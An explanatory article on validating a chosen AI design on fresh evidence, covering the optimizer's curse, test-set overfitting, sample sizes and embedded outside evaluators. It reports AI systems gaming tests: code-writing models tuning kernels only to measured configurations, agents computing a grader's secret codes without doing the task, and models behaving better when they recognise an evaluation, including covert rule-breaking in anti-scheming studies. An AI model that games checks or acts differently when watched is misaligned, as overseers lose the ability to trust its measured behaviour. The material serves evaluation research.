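# Validating a chosen AI design on fresh evidence after selection

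## Why the score that picked a design cannot certify it

Validation after selection is the problem of judging an option that someone chose because it scored best among many. Plant and animal breeders face this problem when they pick parents by measured yield, as do bidders in auctions and internet companies that launch whichever version of a page did best in a trial. The winning score tends to be too high because the winner has usually been somewhat lucky as well as good.

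AI developers now have the same problem. A developer can generate hundreds or thousands of candidate designs, each a complete AI system that includes the model's weights, its prompts, its tools and the program around them. Testing every candidate fully would cost too much, so the developer chooses by a cheaper estimate, called the selection score. This score may come from a modest set of test items or from a predictor, which is a model that estimates how safe or capable a candidate is without running the full test. The developer keeps the top scorer and would then like to tell other people that it is safe.

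### A predictor that ranks designs

The difficulty arises even with a predictor that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. One of its proposed uses is helping people build more capable AI with less danger. Bengio also hopes to use such a system to design safe AI agents, as he writes in *Introducing LawZero*, a post about the nonprofit that develops the idea. Suppose a developer does this in the most direct way, by drawing up a thousand agent designs, having the predictor estimate how likely each is to cause serious harm, and building the one with the lowest estimate.

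Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made the formal safety argument for the predictor a year later, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that a fixed body of evidence supports, and they forbid any training signal that rewards it for what happens after people act on its answers. But they allow the software around the predictor to veto or rank candidate outputs by predicted harm at the point of use. The software withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by a set threshold or more. It may also prefer whichever of several coherent answers has the lowest predicted harm, so long as the criterion is explicit and audited. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, apply the same idea to actions. Before an agent installs a software patch, for example,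 the predictor estimates the chance that the patch will interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness.

The candidates in these schemes are single outputs, such as a prediction to release or an action to take. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss an outside search over agent designs, and their safety theorem does not cover one. The theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor by the product of two terms: the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training loss before training starts, and the most by which training can raise that fraction. Neither term refers to a design that someone later picks with the predictor's help. Bengio and colleagues also leave out the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, adversarial queries, and harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

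Isolated, unintended errors are enough to make a search go wrong. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with harms that require many errors that fit together, and they argue that such patterns are extremely rare unless something selects for them. Their accuracy claim is also an average over queries. With enough training, the share of badly overconfident answers shrinks towards zero, but some may remain at any finite stage. Suppose one design in a thousand is wrongly rated "almost certainly safe". A developer who asks about a single design will rarely encounter this error, but one who asks about a thousand has a 63% chance of having at least one such design in the pool, if the errors are independent. That design will be at or near the top of the ranking, because the developer ranks designs by this rating. The 2025 proposal similarly warns that pursuing a goal that is hard to reach within a safety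 specification can lead to a loophole in the specification.

### Estimates, noise and bounds

The true value of a design is the result that unlimited testing would give. An estimate approximates that value from limited evidence, and its error is the estimate minus the true value. The error consists of noise, which changes each time the measurement is repeated and averages zero over many repeats, and bias, which stays the same. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely a quantity scatters around its average.

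A tester calculates a 95% lower confidence bound from an estimate, using a rule that puts the bound below the true value in 95% of repeated tests. If the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the bound is the estimate minus 1.64 standard deviations of the noise. False acceptance means approving a design whose true value is below what the developer requires.

The 95% holds for a candidate that the tester chose before seeing any scores. *Selective Inference* (García Rasines, 2023), a lecture course on statistical methods for restoring valid conclusions after selection, gives an example of choosing afterward. In it, n candidates have equal true value, each gets a score with normal noise, and the tester puts an ordinary two-sided 90% interval around the highest score. Once n is more than a few, the interval contains the true value with a probability of about 0.95 to the power n,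 which is 60% for 10 candidates and under 1% for 100. Each interval is valid for a candidate chosen in advance, and the failure comes entirely from choosing which interval to report after seeing the scores.

### The optimizer's curse, step by step

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. It is also called the "winner's curse" and "post-decision surprise", and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats all three as one phenomenon, an instance of regression to the mean. The overstatement is the winner's selection score minus its true value.

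*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that assumes only that the scores are unbiased, not that they follow a bell curve. Call the top scorer W and the truly best candidate B; they may be the same one. W's true value is at most B's, so W's overstatement (its score minus its true value) is at least W's score minus B's true value. W also scored at least as high as B, so that difference is at least B's score minus B's true value, which is B's error. Nobody picked B for its score, so B's error averages zero. W's overstatement therefore averages zero or more, and it averages more than zero whenever luck can put the wrong candidate on top.

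To see how large it gets, suppose true values are normally distributed across designs with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and each score is the true value plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The calculation takes three steps.

1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have standard deviation S = √(τ² + σ²).
2. The highest of N scores averages κS, where κ is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 10 draws κ is 1.54, and for 1,000 it is 3.24.
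3. Among all candidates that score v, the average true value is hv, where h = τ² / (τ² + σ²) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between designs. The other candidates' scores add nothing to what v reveals about this one, so the rule holds for the winner too.

The winner's true value therefore averages hκS, and its score overstates that value by (1 − h)κS on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same expression for language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions. It reports final scores 13 to 20 percentage points too high on the smallest test sets.

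If τ and σ are both 1, the differences in merit between designs are about the size of the errors in their scores. Then S is 1.41 and h is one half, so half of the winner's score is merit.

| | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's average score | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Winner's average true value | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Average overstatement | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Average true value of the best design in the pool | 1.5 | 3.2 |
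| How often an ordinary 95% lower bound holds for the winner | 75% | 19% |

The larger search is worth having. It delivers a design about twice as good, measured from the average candidate. It also doubles the overstatement, and it wrecks the confidence bound, which now fails four times in five. So there is nothing contradictory in a developer being right to choose the top scorer and wrong to quote its score. (Being right to choose it does depend on all the scores being equally noisy. A score of 2.5 with an error of standard deviation 2 points to a true value of only 0.5, while a score of 2 with an error of standard deviation 1 points to 1.0.)

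How this affects safety decisions depends on the required value. Suppose the developer requires a true value of 2 and approves any winner whose selection score exceeds 2. A winner with a score of 2.2 passes, but its true value is below 2 about nine times in ten. Even a winner with a score of 4.6, far above the threshold, has a true value below 2 about one time in three.

A lone candidate that scored 2.2 would also be worth 1.1 on average. Provided the developer knows how true values and errors are distributed, the expected true value at a given score is the same however many rivals there are. Having more candidates does make a high top score more likely. A single candidate reaches 2.2 about 6% of the time, and over many repeats its lucky scores balance its unlucky ones. With ten candidates, 2.2 is a typical top score, and the unlucky scores belong to designs the developer has already rejected.

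Smith and Winkler's examples, which Ben-Haim reproduces, use fixed true values and noise of standard deviation 1. If the candidates are all equally good, the winner leads only by luck, and its score is overstated by an average of 0.85 for three candidates and 1.54 for ten. The overstatement falls as real differences grow, because the best candidate then wins more often on merit. But it falls more slowly than the 2006 paper reported, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction tracing the mistake to their simulation. With three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement is 0.54, not 0.22 as first printed. At a spacing of two standard deviations it is 0.21, not 0.05, even though the right candidate wins 92% of the time. Anyone who relies on the uncorrected figures will wrongly conclude that a clear front-runner's score is barely overstated.

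Selection inflates the winner's score less when candidates share their errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose scores are each too high or too low with equal chance. If the scores are independent, at least one is too high 75% of the time, and picking the higher one leads to overestimation on average. If they always err together, the chosen score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. Agent designs that use the same underlying model probably share much of their error, which makes the curse milder than the formula for independent errors implies. The shared error doesn't affect the ranking, because it raises or lowers every score alike, but it remains in the winner's score and biases it if it tends in one direction.

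### Noise, bias and fitting to the test

Picking the design with the best score tends to inflate that score in much the same way whatever the source of error. The remedy depends on the source, though, and a developer can spend a great deal on testing that addresses the wrong one.

Noise is the easiest to deal with. If a score comes from 100 randomly drawn test items, a different 100 would have given a different score. Using four times as many items halves the noise. In the example, that lowers the score of the best of 1,000 designs from 4.6 to 3.6 and raises its true value from 2.3 to 2.9, because less noise also leads to a better choice. Alternatively, the developer can retest only the winner on newly drawn items. The noise in the new score did not affect which design was chosen, so on average that score is neither too high nor too low.

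Measuring again does not correct bias in the predictor, which may give a design the same score every time and be wrong by the same amount every time. Suppose a predictor learned from systems whose documentation was mostly accurate, and so overrates any design with reassuring documentation. A developer who searches a thousand designs will tend to select one with very reassuring documentation. This bias inflates the selected design's score just as noise does, because the error varies between designs and overrated designs collect at the top of the ranking. The developer needs a measurement that does not depend on the predictor, which normally means building the design and testing it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reports that even evaluation models trained on separate data can leave spurious gains in place, so a second predictor may not be an adequate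 substitute.

Fitting to the test happens when whoever proposes the candidates, human or machine, can see the test items or learn from the results. The proposer then changes the designs in ways that raise the score on those items but do little elsewhere. Unlike a lucky score, a score raised this way holds up when the same items are run again. Adding more items helps little if the proposer sees those too. The developer needs items that the search has never used, and sometimes a different way of marking them. Lu and Bengio describe a case from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents worked on cybersecurity challenges that each asked them to exploit a software flaw and bring back a secret code. The agents found a way to calculate the codes without exploiting anything. The grader checked only the code, so new challenges under the same grader would have had the same weakness.

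A selection score can contain all of these errors, and a developer can't tell from the score alone how much each contributes. Later tests can provide some evidence. If the score drops on new items from the same source, that suggests noise or fitting. If the design holds up on new items but does badly in a different kind of test, bias in the original measurement is the more likely cause.

### One design, or the procedure that found it

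A developer who asks "Is it safe?" may want to know how good this frozen design is, where frozen means that nobody may change it before its test. Or they may want to know how good the designs returned by this search procedure are on average. In the running example, the winners of a search over ten candidates have an average true value of 1.1. Individual winners vary widely around that average. About two thirds have true values between 0.3 and 1.9, and one in eleven is worse than the average candidate the search began with.

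Answering the two questions requires different evidence. To learn about the procedure, the developer must run the whole search many times, from the first proposal to the final choice, and test each winner. A hundred tests of one winner measure that winner very well but count as only one observation of the procedure. Nor does an excellent average show that a particular design is good, since the one about to go into service may be the one in eleven. The average matters to a company that plans to repeat its search every month, but someone approving a single release needs evidence about that specific design.

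Published guarantees often apply to the procedure that produces designs, not to a particular design. For example, the theorem of Bengio and colleagues bounds how often training would produce a dangerous predictor if it were repeated with fresh randomness, but it does not assess the predictor that one run produced. An ordinary confidence bound is also a guarantee about a procedure, and it no longer holds once the scores have been used to choose which design gets the bound. Fresh evidence can restore the guarantee for a frozen design, provided the measurements played no part, directly or through feedback, in producing or choosing it. If the developer edits or retrains the design afterwards, the result is a new candidate, and the old test counts only as one observation of what the procedure tends to produce.

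## Choosing evidence that is independent of the search

Whether a measurement is fresh depends on its history, which the result alone does not reveal. A design that gets 970 of 1,000 test items right scores 97% whether or not its developer spent the previous month studying those items. Most of what makes a test credible therefore has to happen before anyone runs it, and has to be recorded.

### Before the test

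The developer starts with a claim specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "This agent is safe" is too vague. A testable claim might be that an agent that handles refund requests in English, and can pay out at most $200 at a time, makes an unauthorized payment in at most 1% of tasks. This specifies a harm, a rate and the conditions of use. The test items should come from those conditions, and the result applies only to them.

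Writing the claim down in advance stops the developer from choosing it to suit the results. Suppose an unsafe design is tested for five kinds of harm and has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck. If the tests are independent, it will pass at least one of them 23% of the time. A developer who then decides that this was the test that mattered is choosing a claim because of its results, which repeats the mistake made in choosing the design.

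The developer should also set the pass mark and the marking rules before running the test. Suppose the developer will accept at most 10 unauthorized payments in 1,000 refund tasks, and the test produces 12, along with 20 crashed runs. The developer rechecks the 12 and concludes that three were the grader's mistakes. The developer may well be right, but nobody has checked the 968 runs that seemed to go well as carefully, so the correction can only help the design. Rules set in advance would specify which runs to recheck and whether a crash counts as a failure.

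Next the developer freezes the design by keeping an exact copy of the weights, prompts, tools and surrounding program, along with settings such as how long the agent may work on a task. A design that calls another company's model over the internet is hard to freeze, because the supplier may update that model without notice. To prove later that nothing has changed, the developer can compute a hash of each file, a short string that changes if the file does. Depositing the hashes, the claim and the pass mark with an outsider is a form of advance registration, which leading medical journals have required of clinical trials since 2005. The developer can add a hash of the test items to the same record without revealing them.

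The record should also list which people and models have seen the test. The model that proposes new candidates may have read the items in a shared log, and the predictor may have been trained on them. The list should include people with only partial knowledge of the test, because an engineer who has heard only that earlier designs "did badly on the duplicate-invoice tasks" knows what to work on next.

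Several kinds of change make the result unusable. Retraining the model, rewriting a prompt or adding a tool produces a new candidate. If the developer raises the refund limit to $5,000, the design is the same but the claim does not cover its new use. Changing the items, the marking or the pass mark after seeing results replaces the registered test with a different one. The result is also unusable if the items turn out to have leaked to the people or models building the design, because the evidence was then not fresh.

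Developers will want exceptions for harmless edits, such as renaming a log file. This is reasonable if they list the kinds of exempt edit before the test. A safety fix should not be on the list, even if it looks clearly good, because it can change behavior elsewhere. If a failure in the test prompted the fix, the design now depends partly on those test items.

Outside tests of early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during development) can guide improvements, but only tests of the final candidate measure what the company is about to release. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside testers of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, applied a similar principle when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. It committed to publishing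 a further review if later edits to the report materially affected its opinion.

### How fresh the evidence is

Even a carefully registered test may be fresh only in a limited sense. The easiest option is to use new items from the same source that nobody in the search has seen. This addresses luck and overfitting to particular items.

New test items can't reveal that the search fitted the design to a feature they share with the selection set. If every refund request in the selection set concerned a single product, the search may have produced an agent that mishandles orders with several products, and more single-product requests won't expose that. The developer needs to vary something the search held constant, but stay within the conditions the claim covers. If the claim is only about requests in English, a failure on requests in Portuguese would not refute it.

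If the original measurement is biased, validation needs a different method. For example, a real experiment could replace a prediction, or an accountant could check the payments rather than an automatic grader reading the agent's summary.

In the running example, the best of 1,000 designs had an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3. Suppose the predictor scores each design from a sample of its transcripts, and half the variance of its error comes from sampling noise and half from a fixed bias for or against each design. Scoring the winner again on new transcripts removes the noise but not the bias, and gives 3.4 on average, while a real experiment gives 2.3. If the developer requires a value of at least 3, a typical winner would pass the retest but fail the experiment.

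| Fresh evidence | Luck in the selection score | Fitting to particular items | Fitting to conditions all items shared | Bias in the predictor or grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items, same source | Removed | Removed | Remains | Remains |
| New conditions, same method | Removed | Removed | Exposed, if the right condition varies | Mostly remains |
| Different method, new items | Removed | Removed | Remains, unless conditions vary too | Exposed, unless both methods share it |

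A real experiment under the old conditions can miss problems that a cheap test under new conditions would reveal. A developer who can afford it should run a real experiment under new conditions.

### Programs that fitted themselves to the test

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied what happens when language models search for faster programs and the final program must then run under a condition the search never measured. The programs were kernels, small pieces of code that run on a graphics processor (GPU). Of the 22 tasks, 10 came from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Three models wrote the code: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

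Each run began with a starter program and lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In every round, the model received the task description, the best program so far and detailed feedback on its previous attempt, then wrote a revised version. The test software ran this version on three measured configurations (settings such as the problem size or a cryptographic parameter). The score was the geometric mean of the program's three speeds, each as a fraction of the highest speed the hardware could sustain. If any output was wrong, the score was zero. The new version replaced the best program only if it scored higher.

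Each task also had one held-out configuration, which might be a new size, a new parameter or input data with a different distribution. The test software ran only the final program on it, after the search had ended, so the result never reached the model. The program could read which configuration it was running under, but the task description required code that worked for any of them. None of the prompts included instructions to game the test.

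Gallego completed 65 runs, and 53 produced a win, defined as a program at least 5% faster than the starter on the measured configurations. Of these wins, 37 carried over to the held-out configuration. The other 16 programs (30%) gave wrong output there or were about as fast as the starter or slower. If the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. The real uncertainty is larger because the same tasks and models recur.

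Luck does not explain these failures. Gallego timed each program repeatedly, and repeated scores on tasks limited by computing speed varied by less than 1%. The programs really were faster at the measured configurations, so new input data there would probably have confirmed almost every win. Testing at the held-out configuration revealed the problem because it changed a condition.

Gallego sorts the failures into four modes. The examples below give speeds relative to the starter program, so a figure under 1 means the new program was slower.

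| What went wrong | Cases | Example | Measured speed | Held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the measured case and neglected elsewhere | 9 | Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2, the only degree measured | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong in code that the search never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro used an incorrect constant | 36.5× | Wrong output |
| Method suited only to the measured sizes or data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on evenly spread data | 6.87× | 1.02× |
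| Written for a held-out case that the task description disclosed | 4, all counted as successes | Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a special branch for the disclosed hash function | 10.4× | 15.7× |

The two remaining failures were harmless. The held-out configuration already ran close to the hardware's limit, so no program could have gone much faster.

The tuned programs usually contained an explicit branch, such as one that used the fast code if the degree equals 2. But Opus 4.7 produced one of the worst slowdowns without any branch. Its rewrite of a shared subroutine needed more of the processor's fastest memory. The measured configurations used three copies of the subroutine at a time and ran 2.1 times as fast as before. The held-out configuration used 15 copies, ran out of that memory and fell to 0.34 times the starter's speed. The model's ten rounds of reasoning contained no mention of the held-out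 configuration. It received no feedback on that configuration, so nothing in the search penalized the slowdown.

Wrong output arose in a similar way. In the Gemini example, the constant was off by 5 parts in 2³³ (about 8.6 billion), but no measured configuration used that code, so the search could not detect the error. Someone reading the program could easily have missed it too.

Three of the 12 cryptography task descriptions accidentally named the held-out configuration, and some programs then included a branch written specially for it. Those programs passed, so the 30% failure rate understates how much fitting took place. To test the effect of the disclosure, Gallego reran those three tasks with all three models, once with the details and once without, for a total of 18 new runs. All four branches that depended on the disclosure were absent from the runs without the details.

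Removing the details had a less clear effect on speed. Seven of nine programs passed with the details disclosed and eight of nine without them. In GPT-5.5's runs on a task from the Kyber encryption standard, the held-out speed dropped from 2.31 times the starter's to 0.68 times once the model was no longer told which number to prepare for. Gallego interprets the drop as a real failure that the leak had hidden. But each figure comes from a single run, and Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern on the same task, failing with the details and passing without them. The disappearance of the branches is better evidence than either comparison of speeds. On another task, GPT-5.5 still wrote special-case code for the held-out width, because that width is part of a public standard. It tuned the code equally well for every width, and the program passed.

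The study was also limited to one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and to one run of each pairing of task and model in the main experiment. Gallego later repeated three of the Opus runs. One produced the same harmless program, and the task with the degree-2 branch again ended in a held-out slowdown to 0.89, though in a different way. The third did not reproduce the win behind the 0.34 slowdown. The particular trick therefore varies from run to run, and the 30% should not be read as a general rate. An AI grader, Claude Fable 5, assigned the failure modes under a written rubric, and Gallego reviewed them. A second AI grader, which had not seen the first grades, agreed on the failure mode in 15 of 21 cases and on whether the program had gamed the test at all in 18 of 21. Each task also had only one held-out configuration, and a program that passed on it might fail on another.

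Gallego draws six design rules from the results. Two concern the choice of held-out condition: testers should check the task description for leaks, and should assume that a model can guess any value on a short public list. On two tasks, the held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed tuned programs only because they were not powers of two, the sizes the models had prepared for. A third rule is not to rely on prohibitions. One task description banned building configuration values into the program as constants, and the winning program met this requirement by reading the value at run time and branching on it.

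The fourth rule is to treat automatic scans of the code as a first filter only. A scan for suspicious branches takes little effort and catches many cases, but it would have missed both the memory problem and the wrong constant. Fifth, the held-out test has to measure the quality that the search was improving. Eight of the nine tuned programs gave correct output on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the starter, so a test of correctness alone would have passed them. Finally, testers should report why each design failed as well as how many did, since the count includes failures caused by gaming and by harmless hardware limits.

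Gallego expects the same failures wherever candidates can contain code, but tested only GPU programs. Gallego also proves a theorem on how feedback from a reused test set inflates scores. AI agent designs do contain code, since they include the program around the model. A search could produce an agent that asks for approval before refunding customers in the test database but not before refunding anyone else.

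### When the model recognizes the test

A language model can also distinguish a test from real use without any such branch in the surrounding program. The cues may include implausible customer names or a password left somewhere unusually easy to find. If the model behaves better when cues suggest a test, new items of the same kind will also overstate how well it behaves in real use.

Suppose an agent causes harm in 1% of ordinary tasks, but recognizes 90% of test items and causes no harm on those. If it treats the rest as ordinary tasks, its measured rate of harm is 0.1%. Testing it on ten thousand new items would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 1%. The search can make this worse, because among designs that are equally harmful in use, the one that recognizes the most tests gets the best score. A developer who picks the top scorer is therefore partly selecting for the ability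 to recognize tests.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 0.83 chance of rating a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing would give 0.5. A simple human baseline reached 0.92. Both Gemini and the human baseline did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a concern for anyone testing agents.

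A model that can recognize a test when asked may not act on that recognition. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behavior. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over outside tests.

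Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report it published with the model in 2025, contains similar evidence. The model said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed some of its internal representations of being in a test, some kinds of misbehavior became more common. All of these figures describe models from 2025. The rate of spoken suspicion is also a poor guide to how often a model recognizes a test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

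Later work supports this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint studies with OpenAI on how awareness of testing and oversight affects models' behavior. One result was that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) progresses, models can increasingly favor what a grader seems to reward over what the user asked for. Such training gives a model an incentive to look for signs of a grader.

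The developer can make it harder for the model to recognize a test by building test items from records of real use. The developer can also run matched versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the design behaves differently on the two, recognition matters for this design, but if it behaves the same, that may only mean that the model recognized both as tests. Observing the frozen design in real use, with limited permissions and a person approving consequential actions, is a more direct measurement, but it is slower, and the harm the developer is trying to measure can actually occur.

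### Outside evaluators

An outside body can help keep evidence fresh by writing its own test items, keeping them from the developer and choosing its own methods. OpenAI says that in some of its external testing, outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of a model. But if the developers then change the model in response to an evaluator's findings, the evaluator has become part of the search, even if it is independent of the company.

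The newest arrangements place evaluators inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final model is not enough: severe harm can occur while a company uses a model internally before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as its model, and models may recognize tests. An evaluator who can read training records and reports of internal use has evidence that tests of the final model would not provide.

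In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive information.

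A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots on narrower terms with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of METR's task, which is to look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert oversight and whether anyone would notice.

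Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one of these pilots. For six weeks, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review some of OpenAI's unpublished alignment tests and run some of their own. This could provide a different method of measurement as well as new test items. But OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

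Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

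Talking to employees helps establish whether a test is fresh, because they know its history. Someone who worked on the model may remember that a supposedly unseen set of items was in use in the spring. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz also quotes, Apollo can publish such a remark only with a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence for it, though it can report that OpenAI declined to give a statement.

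Publication terms can also bring back the winner's curse. Suppose five evaluators measure a design equally well and the company releases only the most favorable report. On average, the published figure will be too high by 1.2 standard deviations of the evaluators' error, even if each worked honestly on fresh evidence. A ban on company vetoes on publication prevents this, as does a rule like Apollo's, under which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavorable findings.

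Redaction causes a different problem, because it can leave readers unable to check a conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Redaction was less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in that report that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions.

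Transluce faces a stricter limit, because it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A reader interested in a particular design should therefore check which version the evaluators examined and whether the published results cover it.

None of these pilots is designed as a single registered test of a frozen design. Goodfire's work is the furthest from one because its findings, as OpenAI describes them in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in making models safer. That is a good use of an evaluator, but findings that have guided development can't also serve as independent evidence about the resulting design. A company that wants both advice and an independent test from the same organization could have one team advise the developers while another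 withholds a set of test items for the finished design.

How evaluators are paid raises a further question about their independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond its computing costs. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. For now, companies and evaluators settle these points separately in each agreement.

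## How large the fresh test must be

After freezing a design and registering a claim about it, a developer must decide how many test runs to do. The calculation is simplest when the developer tests one design and makes only one attempt at the test. Putting several finalists through the same test, or trying again after a failure, requires more runs.

### A clean result

A developer wants to claim that the agent that handles refunds makes an unauthorized payment in fewer than 1% of tasks. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of exactly 1%, 100 runs have a 37% chance of containing no failures, so 100 failure-free runs are weak evidence for the claim. The developer needs enough runs that an agent with a 1% failure rate would rarely complete them all without a failure, usually no more than 5% of the time.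 Solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so 299 failure-free runs are enough. A claim of fewer than 0.1% requires 2,995.

For any clean result, the same equation gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied it to eight public test suites. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, puts the rate below 0.57%, and a clean result on the largest suite, with 2,100 items, puts it below 0.14%. A model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an evaluation procedure for false alarms on only 20 components and found none, which shows only that the false-alarm rate is below 13.9%. That was good enough because the tolerance fixed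 beforehand was 20%.

The 95% describes the test, not the chance that a design that passes is good. Suppose one in ten frozen designs is good, failing once in 10,000 tasks, and the rest are bad, failing once in 100. With 299 runs and no failures allowed, nearly all the good designs pass, along with 5% of the bad ones. Because there are nine times as many bad designs, they make up 31% of those that pass.

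### Allowing some failures

If failures do occur, the upper bound is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 5% of the time. For k failures in n runs, it is the value of p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. Statisticians call this the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bound. With 1,000 runs it is 0.30% for no failures, 0.47% for one, 0.91% for four and 1.69% for ten. The pass mark of 10 failures in 1,000 that served as an example earlier is therefore too lenient for a claim of 1% at 95% confidence. A design that fails exactly 1% of the time would meet it 58% of the time. The right pass mark for 1,000 runs is four.

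A test that allows no failures rejects many good designs. With 1,000 runs and no failures allowed, a design that fails once in 1,000 tasks passes only 37% of the time, even though its failure rate is a third of the 0.3% limit that a pass would support. A design that fails once in 10,000 tasks passes 90% of the time. Allowing no failures therefore suits a developer whose design fails far less often than claimed. Other developers would do better to use more runs and permit a few failures.

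Each row below supports the same claim, a failure rate under 1% at 95% confidence.

| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 913 | 4 | 52% | 99.8% |
| 1,693 | 10 | 77% | Over 99.9% |

The developer has to choose a row before the test starts. Someone who plans 299 runs, sees one failure and continues to 473 gives the design a second chance to pass, so a bad design will pass more than 5% of the time.

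### Runs that resemble one another

All these figures assume independent runs. Runs on a test set are rarely independent, because people build items from templates, write ten variants of one scenario, or run each item several times. If the agent handles one duplicate invoice correctly, it will probably handle the next nine correctly too, so those nine add little evidence.

Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. This gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would measure the average equally well. Kaur notes that the correction is only an approximation for bounding rare failures. Modeling the groups directly is better, for instance with a beta-binomial model, which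 gives each scenario its own failure rate. The table applies both methods to 100 scenarios with ten variants each and no failures.

| Correlation within a scenario | Effective sample size | Upper bound from effective size | Upper bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 0.57% | 0.43% |
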